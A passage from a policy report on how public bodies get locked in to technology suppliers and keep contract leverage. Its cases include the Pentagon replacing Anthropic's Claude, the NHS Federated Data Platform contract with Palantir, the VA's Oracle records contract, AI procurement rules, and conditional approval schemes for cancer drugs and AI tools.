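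Horizon only partly meets Liebowitz and Margolis's test. The Post Office could not simply buy a better system, because it found that existing products needed heavy adaptation, and its own attempt to build one failed. But it could have avoided some of the switching cost by planning its exit and keeping better records of how the system worked, and it could have started both many years before the contract was due to end.

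### The Pentagon and Claude

The US Defense Department left an AI supplier, Anthropic, much faster, in a dispute over terms of use. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the department wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense officials argued that a supplier must not restrict commanders' lawful use of a critical tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

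| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon gets six months to phase them out |
| Early March | CBS News reports that the military has used Claude in operations against Iran since the order |
| June | The department is testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems |
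| 27 August | The six months run out |
| 10 September | A senior official says that about 90% of the classified work has moved |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court upholds the department's action against Anthropic |
| Mid-October | Palantir's technology chief says that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

President Trump's order banning the U.S. government from using Anthropic came about an hour before a deadline the Pentagon had given the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do business with it, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. He gave the company six months to hand its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). OpenAI announced an agreement for the military's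 classified networks within hours, Scientific American reported, and later added limits on surveillance after criticism.

The department signed a new supplier much faster than it could move the work. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing replacements more than three months after the order. The wartime use of Claude also shows that an order to stop using a system can have little immediate effect. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, relayed the CBS report within a week of the order. The military had six months to stop, so this use was within the timetable, but the department was relying in combat on a product it had just declared a security risk.

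According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the department's side of the talks, gave an update in September, two weeks after the six months had expired. He said that all the work on Maven, Palantir's data-analysis platform for the military, had moved "months ago", and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. So some classified work was still running on Claude a few weeks before Palantir's Shyam Sankar told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used it. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, notes that Sankar was speaking as a contractor to the military. If the September target held, leaving took about seven months.

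Nobody has published what the move cost. Sankar said it had not hampered operations, and Michael said it had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models. Both men had an interest in saying so. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government's platform, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of losing Claude.

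The costs also extended beyond the department. By early March, some contractors had started to cut ties with Anthropic, which says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. The appeals court ruled against the company two to one, and the majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear a restricted model shutting down mid-operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic disagreed and said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

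Several things made the exit easier than the Post Office's. At least three other companies sold models that could do similar work. Much of the military's use ran through Palantir, whose platform could run another company's model without users learning a new product. Palantir, which also supplies the NHS's Federated Data Platform, remained in place. The government was also willing to accept disruption, and few hospitals would be.

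The Pentagon had been locked in to one supplier, and partly to one model, but it ended both kinds of lock-in. Michael called the reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the department now uses several. But it did not reduce its dependence on AI. One official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

### Moving between clouds and between models

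The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2025) found in its final decision on *Cloud services* that fewer than 1% of customers changed cloud supplier in a year. Most AI runs on the servers and software that these suppliers rent out. Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure. The authority blamed the low switching rate on technical differences between the services and fees for taking data out, and recommended considering special rules for both companies.

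Satisfied customers also stay, so a low rate of switching is not enough to show harmful lock-in, and the authority also relies on the barriers it found. Fees for moving data out are the easiest barrier to remove, but they are often a small part of the total cost of leaving. At nine cents a gigabyte, a customer would pay about $4,500 to take out 50 terabytes. Since 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all offered to waive this charge for customers who leave completely. The waivers do not cover rewriting software that depends on one company's tools, which can cost far more.

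The EU has gone further than the UK. Its Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch. A contract may not require more than two months' notice, and the old supplier must normally complete the transfer within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The supplier must also let the customer retrieve its data for at least 30 days afterwards. Suppliers may charge up to their own costs for the transfer until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that.

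A supplier can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and services built for a single customer are exempt from some of the Act's duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some older, customised contracts and for smaller suppliers. Many AI products sold over the internet probably count as cloud services under the Act. In the hospital example, the Act would reduce the £0.8m for data and perhaps part of the £1.0m for integration, but not the £1.2m for retraining and lost know-how.

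AI customers seem to switch suppliers more often than cloud customers do. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns a stake in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025). In the previous year, 11% had changed supplier, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had made no change. The sample is small and the respondents were people who build products with AI, so the 11% cannot be compared directly with the cloud rate. The survey does suggest that most customers adopt new models without changing supplier. Supplier lock-in would produce this pattern, but so would customer satisfaction.

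Replacing a model can be difficult even when the contract is easy to end. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the formatting of instructions, such as spacing and punctuation, without changing their meaning. In the most extreme case, one model's accuracy on a task varied by 76 percentage points. Formats that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. Newer models are probably less sensitive to formatting, but a buyer cannot assume that instructions tuned to one model will work with its replacement.

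Customers who stay with a supplier can face the same problem. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version, under the same product name. One unusual task is weak evidence of a model's general ability, but a customer whose work depended on it would have faced the costs of switching without changing supplier.

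### Giving up AI for a task

None of these organisations attempted the exit whose cost is hardest to estimate. Hila offers a theoretical account of how that exit becomes difficult. Each worker saves time by accepting an AI system's answer without checking it. If most workers do so, the quality of the knowledge they share declines, but no worker gains much by being the only one to start checking again. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off, and argues that shared standards and institutional rules can prevent it.

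The model does not measure how often this happens, but it implies that a buyer cannot work out the cost of giving up AI by adding up what each member of staff would need to relearn. If a hospital's doctors have stopped checking AI summaries of patient records, and the hospital has shortened appointments as a result, a doctor who starts reading the full record again will fall behind. The hospital would have to restore longer appointments for everyone, and hire enough people to cover them, before any of the doctors could go back.

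## What a public buyer can win through its contract

A public body that cannot easily leave a supplier may still be able to change what the supplier does. Its main tool is contract leverage, the power it has because it can credibly withhold payment, renewal or future work. A buyer has most of this power before it signs. How much it keeps afterwards depends on the terms it negotiated and on how quickly it lets the system spread.

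### Where leverage comes from and why it fades

A supplier gives way when it would lose more by refusing than by agreeing. A buyer therefore needs a credible alternative, such as a rival's product, an older system that still works, or staff who can do the job by hand. At an extension point, the buyer can switch to that alternative without paying a penalty. Between extension points, payment tied to results lets it withhold money. Owning the data and the configurations (the settings, rules and connections that fit a product to one organisation) makes the alternative cheaper, because a new supplier can reuse them.

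Suppose 100 hospitals use an AI system and want the supplier to let outside auditors see its error logs, as a rival already does. Access to the logs is worth £0.5m to each hospital. In the first year, leaving would cost each hospital £0.2m, so the supplier has good reason to believe they would go if it refused. By the third year, the hospitals have connected the system to other software and staff have built their routines around it, so leaving would cost £0.8m each. Together they would have to spend £80m to get access worth £50m, so the supplier has little reason to believe they would leave.

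A buyer can also lose leverage by delaying. If choosing and installing a replacement takes 18 months, the buyer has to start 18 months before the extension point. A supplier that sees no tender with a year to go can assume that the buyer will extend, even if ministers say otherwise in public.

The buyer usually keeps some leverage over work it has not yet awarded. Refusing to add new sites is much easier for it than removing a system from sites that rely on it, and the supplier may badly want the new sites.

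### The NHS Federated Data Platform

The NHS in England negotiated several of these protections when it bought its Federated Data Platform. This software links information that hospitals hold in separate systems, such as waiting lists, bed numbers and operating-theatre schedules. Each NHS trust has its own version and controls the data in it, while NHS England, the national body, runs another for planning (Powell, 2026, *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). The platform is mainly a data system, not a language model, but a hospital buying AI has to settle the same questions about data, exit and proof of benefit.

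Palantir, the American data-analysis company, began working on NHS data in 2020, when it charged £1 for the first months of work on a Covid-19 data store. By the end of that year it had a two-year contract worth about £23m. NHS England later held an open competition for the new platform, and in November 2023 it awarded a seven-year contract worth up to £330m to a group led by Palantir, with Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS.

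NHS England committed itself to only the first three of those years, from March 2024. It could then extend the contract by two years, then by one, then by one more, up to March 2031. People often call the March 2027 date a break clause. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the health minister Preet Kaur Gill agreed with an MP that the contract would end then unless the government extended it. That ought to help a buyer who wants to leave, but officials had to give Palantir 90 days' notice if they were not extending, so they had to decide by December 2026.

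NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists the other protections against lock-in. The NHS can export its data at any time, the contract sets out how to move to another supplier, and NHS staff run many of the national products. Ownership is divided as follows.

| Item | Who owns it | What happens if the supplier changes |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | The NHS; Palantir has no rights in it | The NHS exports it |
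| The Canonical Data Model, a common set of definitions for things like beds and referrals | The NHS | The NHS reuses it |
| Products that the NHS commissioned or built | The NHS | Engineers may have to rebuild the parts that rely on Palantir's tools |
| Foundry, the software underneath | Palantir | The NHS replaces it |

Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault with a deposit box for each hospital. A hospital can take its box to another bank, but it has to leave behind the bank's tools it used to build the contents. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had studied the contract, told the same hearing that "know-how" belonged entirely to Palantir, and that he had never seen this in a contract before. Sir Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute advised MPs to make sure the data model contained none of Palantir's intellectual property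 and to get a warranty saying so. Owning the data model is much less useful if another company cannot legally or practically use it.

### How the NHS used up its leverage

The contract set a target of 100 trusts by the end of the second year. The NHS beat it. By the end of March 2026, 117 of England's 134 acute trusts, which run general hospitals, were using the platform. By the end of May, 139 trusts of all kinds were live and 170 had signed up. A target for uptake gives everyone involved a reason to spread the system, which also makes it harder to leave, and the target can be met even if no patient benefits.

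National policy also favoured the platform. Planning guidance issued in October 2025 said that all trusts and integrated care boards, the bodies that plan local services, should join it and start using its core products by 2028/29. NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025) describes an "FDP first" policy, under which organisations making new or renewed investments had to consider the platform before other options. Officials told MPs that this was not a mandate, and that places with better local tools could keep them.

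Those local tools were the best alternative the NHS had. Hennessy said his own board's system could match anything Palantir's platform did for a body of that kind, and also included records from family doctors and social care. Leeds, Dorset, Kent, London and the Thames Valley had their own systems. Each area that moved to the national platform would leave ministers with one fewer working example to point to in a negotiation. Hennessy thought the risk of lock-in was greatest where hospitals had little before and were building everything on Palantir's software. Those places also gained the most from it.

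The NHS was also losing the people it would need for a move. The government had told integrated care boards to halve their costs, and Hennessy said skilled data staff had left through voluntary redundancy. Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England director responsible for the platform, accepted that there would be fewer digital staff than before.

By the summer of 2026, the NHS had little time left to leave the contract by March 2027. The first procurement had taken more than 15 months. Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer for the health department and NHS England, told MPs that changing a system like this takes between one and three years, with the tender and the handover usually running at the same time. By that estimate, the NHS would have had to start somewhere between March 2024, the month the contract began, and March 2026.

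When MPs asked Bhayat in June whether a new supplier could be in place by the following March, he said he was waiting for commercial advice. Hennessy thought it was not too late, provided the NHS bought separate components that met common standards instead of another all-in-one product. Thompson warned that any exit would delay the benefits, because the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform while the new one caught up.

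### The dispute over benefits

There was disagreement over whether those benefits were worth protecting. Ministers and officials have given very different totals, which the blogger thomaster traced through the public records.

| Source | Benefits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Original business case | About £777m | Seven years |
| Minister in Parliament, April 2026 | Up to £2.4bn | Ten years, according to later evidence |
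| Government major-projects data, 2025/26 | £808m | Whole programme, with a lifetime cost of £1,084m |

The minister attributed the £2.4bn to "independent estimates", then six days later corrected the record to "our estimates". According to thomaster, the £1,084m should not be subtracted from the £808m to conclude that the programme loses money, because the figures may not cover the same periods or kinds of benefit. The lifetime cost also covers much more than Palantir's contract. No published reconciliation shows how the three totals relate.

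The claims about hospital performance came from before-and-after comparisons. NHS England reported that 111,589 more patients had operations in hospitals using the platform's theatre-scheduling tool than in earlier periods. If a hospital did 1,000 operations a month before it had the tool and 1,100 afterwards, a before-and-after comparison would put the tool's effect at 100 extra operations a month. But if similar hospitals without the tool went from 1,000 to 1,080 over the same months, a better estimate of its effect is 20.

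Some of the measures are also hard to interpret. Hennessy pointed out that a new system helps staff take people off a waiting list if they have died, been treated elsewhere or no longer need treatment. The list gets shorter, but the people still on it aren't necessarily seen sooner.

The sharpest challenge concerned OPTICA, a tool on the platform that helps hospitals discharge patients. NHS England reported that delays fell by 13% to 16% among patients who had stayed more than a week. The Health Foundation, an independent charity, compared trusts that had adopted OPTICA with those that had not and found no measurable improvement in discharges. However, its analysis included all patients, while NHS England's covered only the longer stays for which the tool is meant. A benefit limited to those patients could be hard to see in the wider group, so the charity's result weakens the official claim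 but does not refute it.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official figures, said the competing accounts were creating a "confused picture" for patients and the public. It did not rule on who was right, but it got NHS England to say on its main benefits page that its comparisons cannot show cause and effect, to publish more figures for individual trusts, and to make clear that it had not written or verified the hospitals' success stories. NHS England also agreed to make OPTICA a priority in the independent evaluation. Separately, the Financial Times reported in August that NHS England would recalculate the operations and discharge figures after its own staff raised concerns about the baseline.

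Critics' figures have weaknesses too. The campaign group Foxglove found that a third of trusts using the tools were doing fewer operations than before, but this is another before-and-after comparison and cannot show that the platform did harm. According to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), freedom of information requests showed that 29 trusts listed as benefiting had not used the system at all. If so, that is a more serious problem for the official count, because those trusts could not have benefited from it.

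The strongest evidence in the platform's favour is a 2026 study in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* of the theatre tool at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital. It found better use of operating theatres, even after allowing for trends that were already under way. The study covers only one hospital, which was enthusiastic about the tool.

### The decision to extend

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) records that on 3 June the committee urged ministers to use the 2027 date to leave Palantir and either build a replacement or find a British supplier. In July the Health and Social Care Committee also called for a move away from Palantir, citing public trust, doubts about the benefits and the existence of alternatives.

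NHS England said its contract review would consider uptake, product development, benefits, its own strategy and the supplier market, but it did not say what finding on any of these would lead it to leave. In June, an MP asked the government whether it would publish the criteria and performance measures before deciding, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). If NHS England had published a threshold at the start of the contract, Palantir would have known what it had to achieve, and it would have been harder for either side to argue afterwards about what counted as success.

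The government announced its decision on 16 November 2026. James Frith, a health minister, told the Commons that Palantir would keep the work until March 2029 and that a new tender would decide who took over after that. He wanted the next platform to use open standards so that the NHS would not be tied to a single technology. Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that officials had judged a change of supplier within four months too disruptive, and EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS* gives the official reason as continuity of care.

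Foxglove called the four-month argument "nonsense" because the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support if the NHS ends it. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025) confirms that Palantir must help with planning a new tender, the exit and the transition. The software could therefore have kept running until about the same date as under the extension, even if the NHS had ended the contract in 2027.

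During those two years, Palantir's main task under an exit would have been to hand over, whereas under an extension it remains the normal supplier and can add users and features. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) quotes an email in which Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs how the company would use the time to position itself for future contracts. Hegarty works for Foxglove and wants Palantir out, but a company in Palantir's position would be expected to do this. The extension's one real advantage is that hospitals can keep improving the tools they use while the NHS runs its tender, whereas the bridging clause was untested.

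*UK to end Palantir's NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid for the next contract. That decision affects how much leverage the government has left. If Palantir hopes to win again, it has a reason to cooperate and keep its prices down, but it would know more than any rival about how hospitals use the platform and would not have to pay for a migration. If ministers exclude it, rivals get a fairer chance, but the government can rely only on the exit terms to make Palantir cooperate.

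The timetable is also tight. The government expects to start the tender in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months over it, so it would choose a supplier between January and June 2029. Even the earliest date leaves about two months for the handover, which Thompson thought could take years. The NHS can prepare some of the work earlier, and Good Law Project says the transition starts in January 2027. But unless the tender moves faster, hospitals will probably still be running Palantir's software after March 2029, which the contract's two unused one-year options would allow.

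### An evaluation that misses both decisions

In February 2026, NHS England commissioned an independent evaluation led by Imperial College London. Imperial plans to compare trusts that use the platform with trusts that do not, where possible, and to allow for seasonal changes and other NHS schemes. It accepts that this approach cannot fully establish cause and effect. The evaluation is much better designed than anything ministers had in November 2026, when they relied on a separate commercial review.

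| Date | The contract | The evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | NHS England chooses Palantir's group | |
| March 2024 | The first three years begin | |
| February 2026 | | NHS England commissions Imperial |
| November 2026 | The government extends to 2029 | |
| July to December 2027 | The new tender opens | |
| January to June 2029 | The government chooses the next supplier | |
| March 2029 | The extension runs out | |
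| April 2029 | | Imperial delivers its final report |

If the tender opens before October 2027, the government will choose a supplier before the final report arrives. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere hükümeti, ABD merkezli yazılım şirketi Palantir ile sözleşmesini 2029'a kadar sürdürecek* (2026), citing the BBC, says the tender will open next summer, which suggests an award around the start of 2029. A later tender might still be undecided when the report arrives in April, but companies would already have bid against requirements written without its evidence.

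The government could ask now for interim findings, which could fix part of this. Stan and thomaster each give a date for the final report and mention no earlier one. Results by mid-2027 would let officials exclude ineffective tools from the next specification, and results by late 2028 could still inform a decision on whether to use one of the remaining options.

MPs suspected that the late date showed ministers had already decided to extend. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health policy think tank, thought NHS England had simply taken a long time to award the evaluation. Bhayat denied that anyone had assumed an extension. The dates fit either account. Imperial's evaluation will take 38 months, so even if NHS England had commissioned it on the day it chose Palantir, the report would have arrived in January 2027, a month after the deadline for giving notice. The evaluation could have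 informed the first extension only if NHS England had arranged it before the platform contract, or had accepted an earlier report on the first trusts to join.

### The Veterans Affairs health-records contract

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs about 170 medical centres for veterans, regained more bargaining power than the NHS did. In 2018 it gave the records company Cerner a contract worth up to $10bn, without competitive bidding, to replace VistA, a system that its own staff had built over decades. The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched in October 2020. Staff there struggled with the new system, and the department's inspector general found that the system had harmed patients by sending thousands of orders for care to a queue that nobody was checking. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022. An independent estimate that year put the programme's total cost at nearly $50bn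 over 28 years.

In April 2023, with five medical centres using the system, the department stopped all further installations. The contract's first five-year term ended the following month, and the department used the expiry to renegotiate. It replaced a single five-year extension with five one-year terms. It also set stricter targets for outages, response times to clinicians' requests for help, and the exchange of records with other hospitals and software. Oracle would owe the department larger credits when it missed those targets.

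The department had a credible alternative because VistA was still running almost everywhere. It could stop the roll-out without closing any wards, and most of what Oracle stood to earn depended on the installations the department was withholding. The department was in this position partly because the roll-out had gone so badly that it had hardly spread. By contrast, when the NHS reached its own first extension point, nearly every acute trust was already using the platform.

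The yearly terms give the department five dates on which to press Oracle instead of one. They are less useful for hospitals that have already switched, because nobody could replace their records system in a year. The threat of not renewing therefore applies mainly to new sites. It will weaken as the department moves more hospitals off VistA, along with the staff who know how to maintain it.

Only one more centre switched between the new terms and the start of 2026, a hospital in North Chicago that the department shares with the military. The department then scheduled 13 sites for 2026, starting with four in Michigan in April, and aimed to finish the national roll-out by 2031. The system became more stable after 2023, but this does not prove that the penalties worked, because the department had also paused the roll-out, given staff time to fix known faults and put pressure on a new owner with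 a reputation to protect. Credits for outages also do little about a design that slows doctors down, unless the contract measures that slowdown too.

### Rules for buying AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office tried to write some of these lessons into general rules in memorandum M-25-22. It tells civilian agencies buying AI to guard against lock-in through terms on transferring knowledge, moving data and models to another supplier, clear licensing and transparent prices. Suppliers may not use an agency's non-public data to train their commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. The rules cover new tenders from about the start of October 2025. They also cover renewals of older contracts, which matters most for systems already in use.

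The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it did not govern the classified work for which the Pentagon had to replace Claude. It also leaves agencies to turn its principles into enforceable clauses. For example, "data portability" could mean a usable copy of every record, instruction and correction that staff have made, or a single file that no other product can read. An agency can find out which it has bought by requesting a trial export in the first year and asking a rival vendor to load it.

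A July 2025 presidential order on political neutrality in language models contains a stronger contract term. It requires federal contracts for those models to charge the supplier for decommissioning if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke the order's rules and failed to fix the violation. A similar clause could cover safety failures or missed performance targets. The supplier that caused the exit would then pay part of the switching cost, which would keep the agency's threat to leave credible for longer.

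Britain has comparable rules. Official guidance on buying AI has warned public bodies about lock-in since 2020. Under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, a public body signing a contract worth more than £5m must normally publish at least three performance indicators and report on them every year. The NHS platform contract predates that duty. If the Act had applied, the public might have seen regular scores against fixed measures, though the buyer could still have chosen to measure uptake again.

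### Software for a dollar

The low price of AI products makes it harder for public buyers to keep their leverage. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US agencies, announced that agencies could get ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. The offers lasted from about a year to 18 months.

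A buyer who pays $1 has no meaningful payment to withhold. An order of that size also falls far below the value at which federal rules call for a competition, so an agency can give a tool to all its staff without the scrutiny a large contract would bring. If 50,000 employees use a free assistant for a year and the normal price is $20 a month each, the agency then faces a bill of $12m a year, after its staff have become used to the tool. Palantir similarly charged £1 for the Covid-19 data store. Other companies could compete for the later platform, so the low price did not necessarily win Palantir the later contracts, but the company entered that competition already familiar with the NHS's data.

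Introductory offers can still be good for the buyer. Several companies made them at once, so an agency could try two or three assistants side by side at almost no cost and measure which, if any, helped. It could also leave some teams without the tool for comparison, which is much easier before staff are used to it. The offer works against the buyer mainly when the agency gives one product to everybody, agrees no price for the second year and measures only log-ins.

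The UK government has also signed memorandums of understanding that are not legally binding, including with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They set out plans to explore uses of AI in public services and share information on security. They commit neither side to a purchase. They may give officials early access to products and technical advice, but they provide no leverage over how a product behaves once a department depends on it, because the government has no payment to stop and no obligation to enforce. If such an agreement leads to a purchase, the protections have to be in the purchase contract.

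### Contracts as a substitute for law

Since few governments have passed detailed laws on AI, some officials use their buying power to set standards. *Lawfare*, a website on law and national security, published an argument in 2026 that procurement is a weak substitute for law. A contract binds only the people who sign it. The buyer can waive a clause or choose not to enforce it, and a patient the clause was meant to protect usually cannot object. Terms differ between agencies, change with each government and may be secret. When the health department published the Palantir contract in 2023, most of the pages were blank, and it released more only after Good Law Project took legal action.

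The NHS case supports much of this. The clearest corrections to the public record came from people outside the contract. Foxglove and journalists used freedom of information law, MPs questioned officials in public, and the statistics regulator obtained the warnings about cause and effect. None of them could have used the contract to do this, and NHS England, as the buyer, had little reason to publicise weak evidence for its own programme.

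A public buyer can act at once, while legislators are still arguing. By December 2026, M-25-22 was in force, but none of the three major bills on advanced AI in the US Congress had passed. A contract can also specify details that no law could, such as the format in which a hospital's records must be exported from a particular system. If enough public bodies ask for the same term, suppliers may find it simplest to offer it to everyone. This works best when buyers act together and early, because a single agency with a $1 subscription and staff who already like the product cannot set a standard for the industry.

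A contract works well for matters between the buyer and the supplier, such as price, outages and the return of data. It protects the rights of third parties poorly, because the buyer may have its own reasons to overlook a harm. Even for matters between buyer and supplier, a law can help by setting minimum terms that a weak or hurried buyer cannot bargain away. The EU's Data Act, for example, gives every cloud customer a right to switch providers. A hospital negotiating with an AI supplier under that law can use whatever leverage it has to ask for other things, such as access for evaluators and a deadline for their first results before the next renewal.

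## Whether conditions hold once people depend on a system

A deadline for results is useful only if somebody acts when a supplier misses it. Drug regulators and health services have set such deadlines for more than thirty years, mostly for cancer drugs, and researchers have counted how often companies met them. Governments now attach similar conditions to AI.

### The Cancer Drugs Fund in England

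England created the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2010 to pay for drugs that NICE had rejected as poor value or had not yet assessed. According to *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?*, ministers meant it to last only until a new way of pricing drugs was ready. Companies, patients' groups and officials could not agree on the new pricing, so the Fund carried on. Its spending rose from £200m in 2011/12 to more than £400m in 2014/15.

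Spending through the Cancer Drugs Fund produced very little knowledge. The National Audit Office reported in 2015 that NHS England lacked the data to assess the Fund's effect on patients' survival. Aggarwal and colleagues examined the 47 indications (approved uses of a drug, such as for one type of cancer) that the Fund covered in January 2015. *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs* quotes their conclusion that most were supported by studies showing "minimal to no benefit in survival".

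In July 2016 NICE took over decisions about which drugs enter the Fund. A drug is now admitted only if it has a "plausible potential" to prove good value once more data arrive, and NICE appraises it again, usually within two years. The reform also fixed the budget at £340m a year and required companies to pay rebates if spending exceeded it. By March 2018 NICE had referred 36 drugs for 53 indications.

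The reformed Fund can drop a drug. In 2017 NICE admitted olaratumab to it, a treatment for soft tissue sarcoma, while a large trial was already running. In January 2019 the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, announced that the trial had found no survival benefit, and doctors stopped prescribing the drug to new patients.

Its data collection has worked less well. *NICE’s early value assessment* describes "widespread noncompliance with agreed data requests" in drug schemes of this kind, and evidence of very uneven quality. The conditional route may also encourage companies to apply sooner. After the reform, the share of NICE's cancer appraisals that relied on very early survival data rose from about 25% to 40%, though a rise of that size could be due to chance.

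### Accelerated approval in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval since 1992. A company first shows that its drug changes an early measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. After approval, it must run a confirmatory trial to check for that benefit.

Many of these trials run late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their deadline. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials of drugs approved between 1992 and 2022 and found that only 34 showed that patients lived longer. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement. A drug can help patients without extending their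 lives, but fewer than half of the trials scored high on a standard scale of clinical benefit.

Companies whose trials showed longer survival got full approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. Withdrawals took even longer. By August 2025, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 31 cancer indications. The 23 that were approved based on trials without a comparison group took five years on average to withdraw, and one took ten. Part of the difference arises because trials of very effective drugs finish sooner. Another reason is that companies have an incentive to hurry only when their results are good.

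Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, counted 15 withdrawals among the 66 cancer indications approved between 2009 and 2022. The FDA can withdraw one indication while the drug stays on sale for others, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, a study by the drug company Amgen. That makes withdrawal easier to accept, but American doctors can still prescribe the drug for the withdrawn use.

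A drug can stay on the market even after its confirmatory trial fails. In April 2021 the FDA asked its cancer advisers about six approved uses of cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials had disappointing results, and they voted to keep four. Roche later withdrew two of those four voluntarily. A company that contests a withdrawal can keep its drug on the market for years. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, held a hearing in 2022 and ended the approval in April 2023, while some doctors and patients' groups argued that women had no other treatment.

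Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, companies must report progress every six months, and the withdrawal procedure is shorter. The count of 18 overdue drugs was made after this change, but it is a poor test of the law because the law could not change how companies had set up trials for drugs already on sale.

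### Medicare's version

Under a stricter scheme called coverage with evidence development, Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, pays for a treatment only if the patient is in an approved study. This is a form of "only in research" approval.

*Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* examined 116 approved studies of 26 treatments and devices. As of July 2023, researchers had completed 32 of the studies, and 53 had led to at least one research paper. The studies had produced 556 papers in total, about half of them from eight patient registries, which record what happens to everyone who receives a treatment.

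Medicare schemes that made coverage conditional on further study seldom led to a decision. *Real-world evidence for coverage determination of treatments for rare diseases* cites a review of 26 such schemes between 2005 and 2021, which had lasted from one to sixteen years. Medicare had dropped the study requirement in three and ended coverage in two, leaving 21 without a conclusion.

A Medicare restriction kept people from becoming dependent on one disputed drug. The FDA gave aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment, accelerated approval in 2021. The next year Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Few people received the drug, and its maker, Biogen, stopped selling it in 2024.

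When NICE admitted olaratumab, the sarcoma trial was already running and NICE had committed to deciding again. Medicare, by contrast, required studies for its unfinished schemes but set no date for acting on them. A date alone is not enough, as the FDA's overdue trials show, so the 2022 law tries to get the trial started before approval.

### AI tools on three-year terms at NICE

NICE began giving conditional approval to medical devices and software in 2022, through its early value assessments. Companies report each year on the evidence they are collecting and submit it, usually after three years. NICE often grants conditional approval. Wong and McArthur's *Learning While Using* reviewed the 12 assessments published in the year to June 2026 and found that NICE had let the NHS use 41 of 89 technologies while companies collected evidence. The only subject on which NICE approved nothing was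 an AI system for reading heart scans.

NICE often still needs basic evidence about the products it evaluates. Harmala, Unwin and colleagues report in *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* that in 15 of 27 published evaluations, an essential gap was whether the product worked better than usual care, or worked for long enough. To fill such gaps, NICE commonly suggests before-and-after studies or comparisons of similar groups rather than randomised trials.

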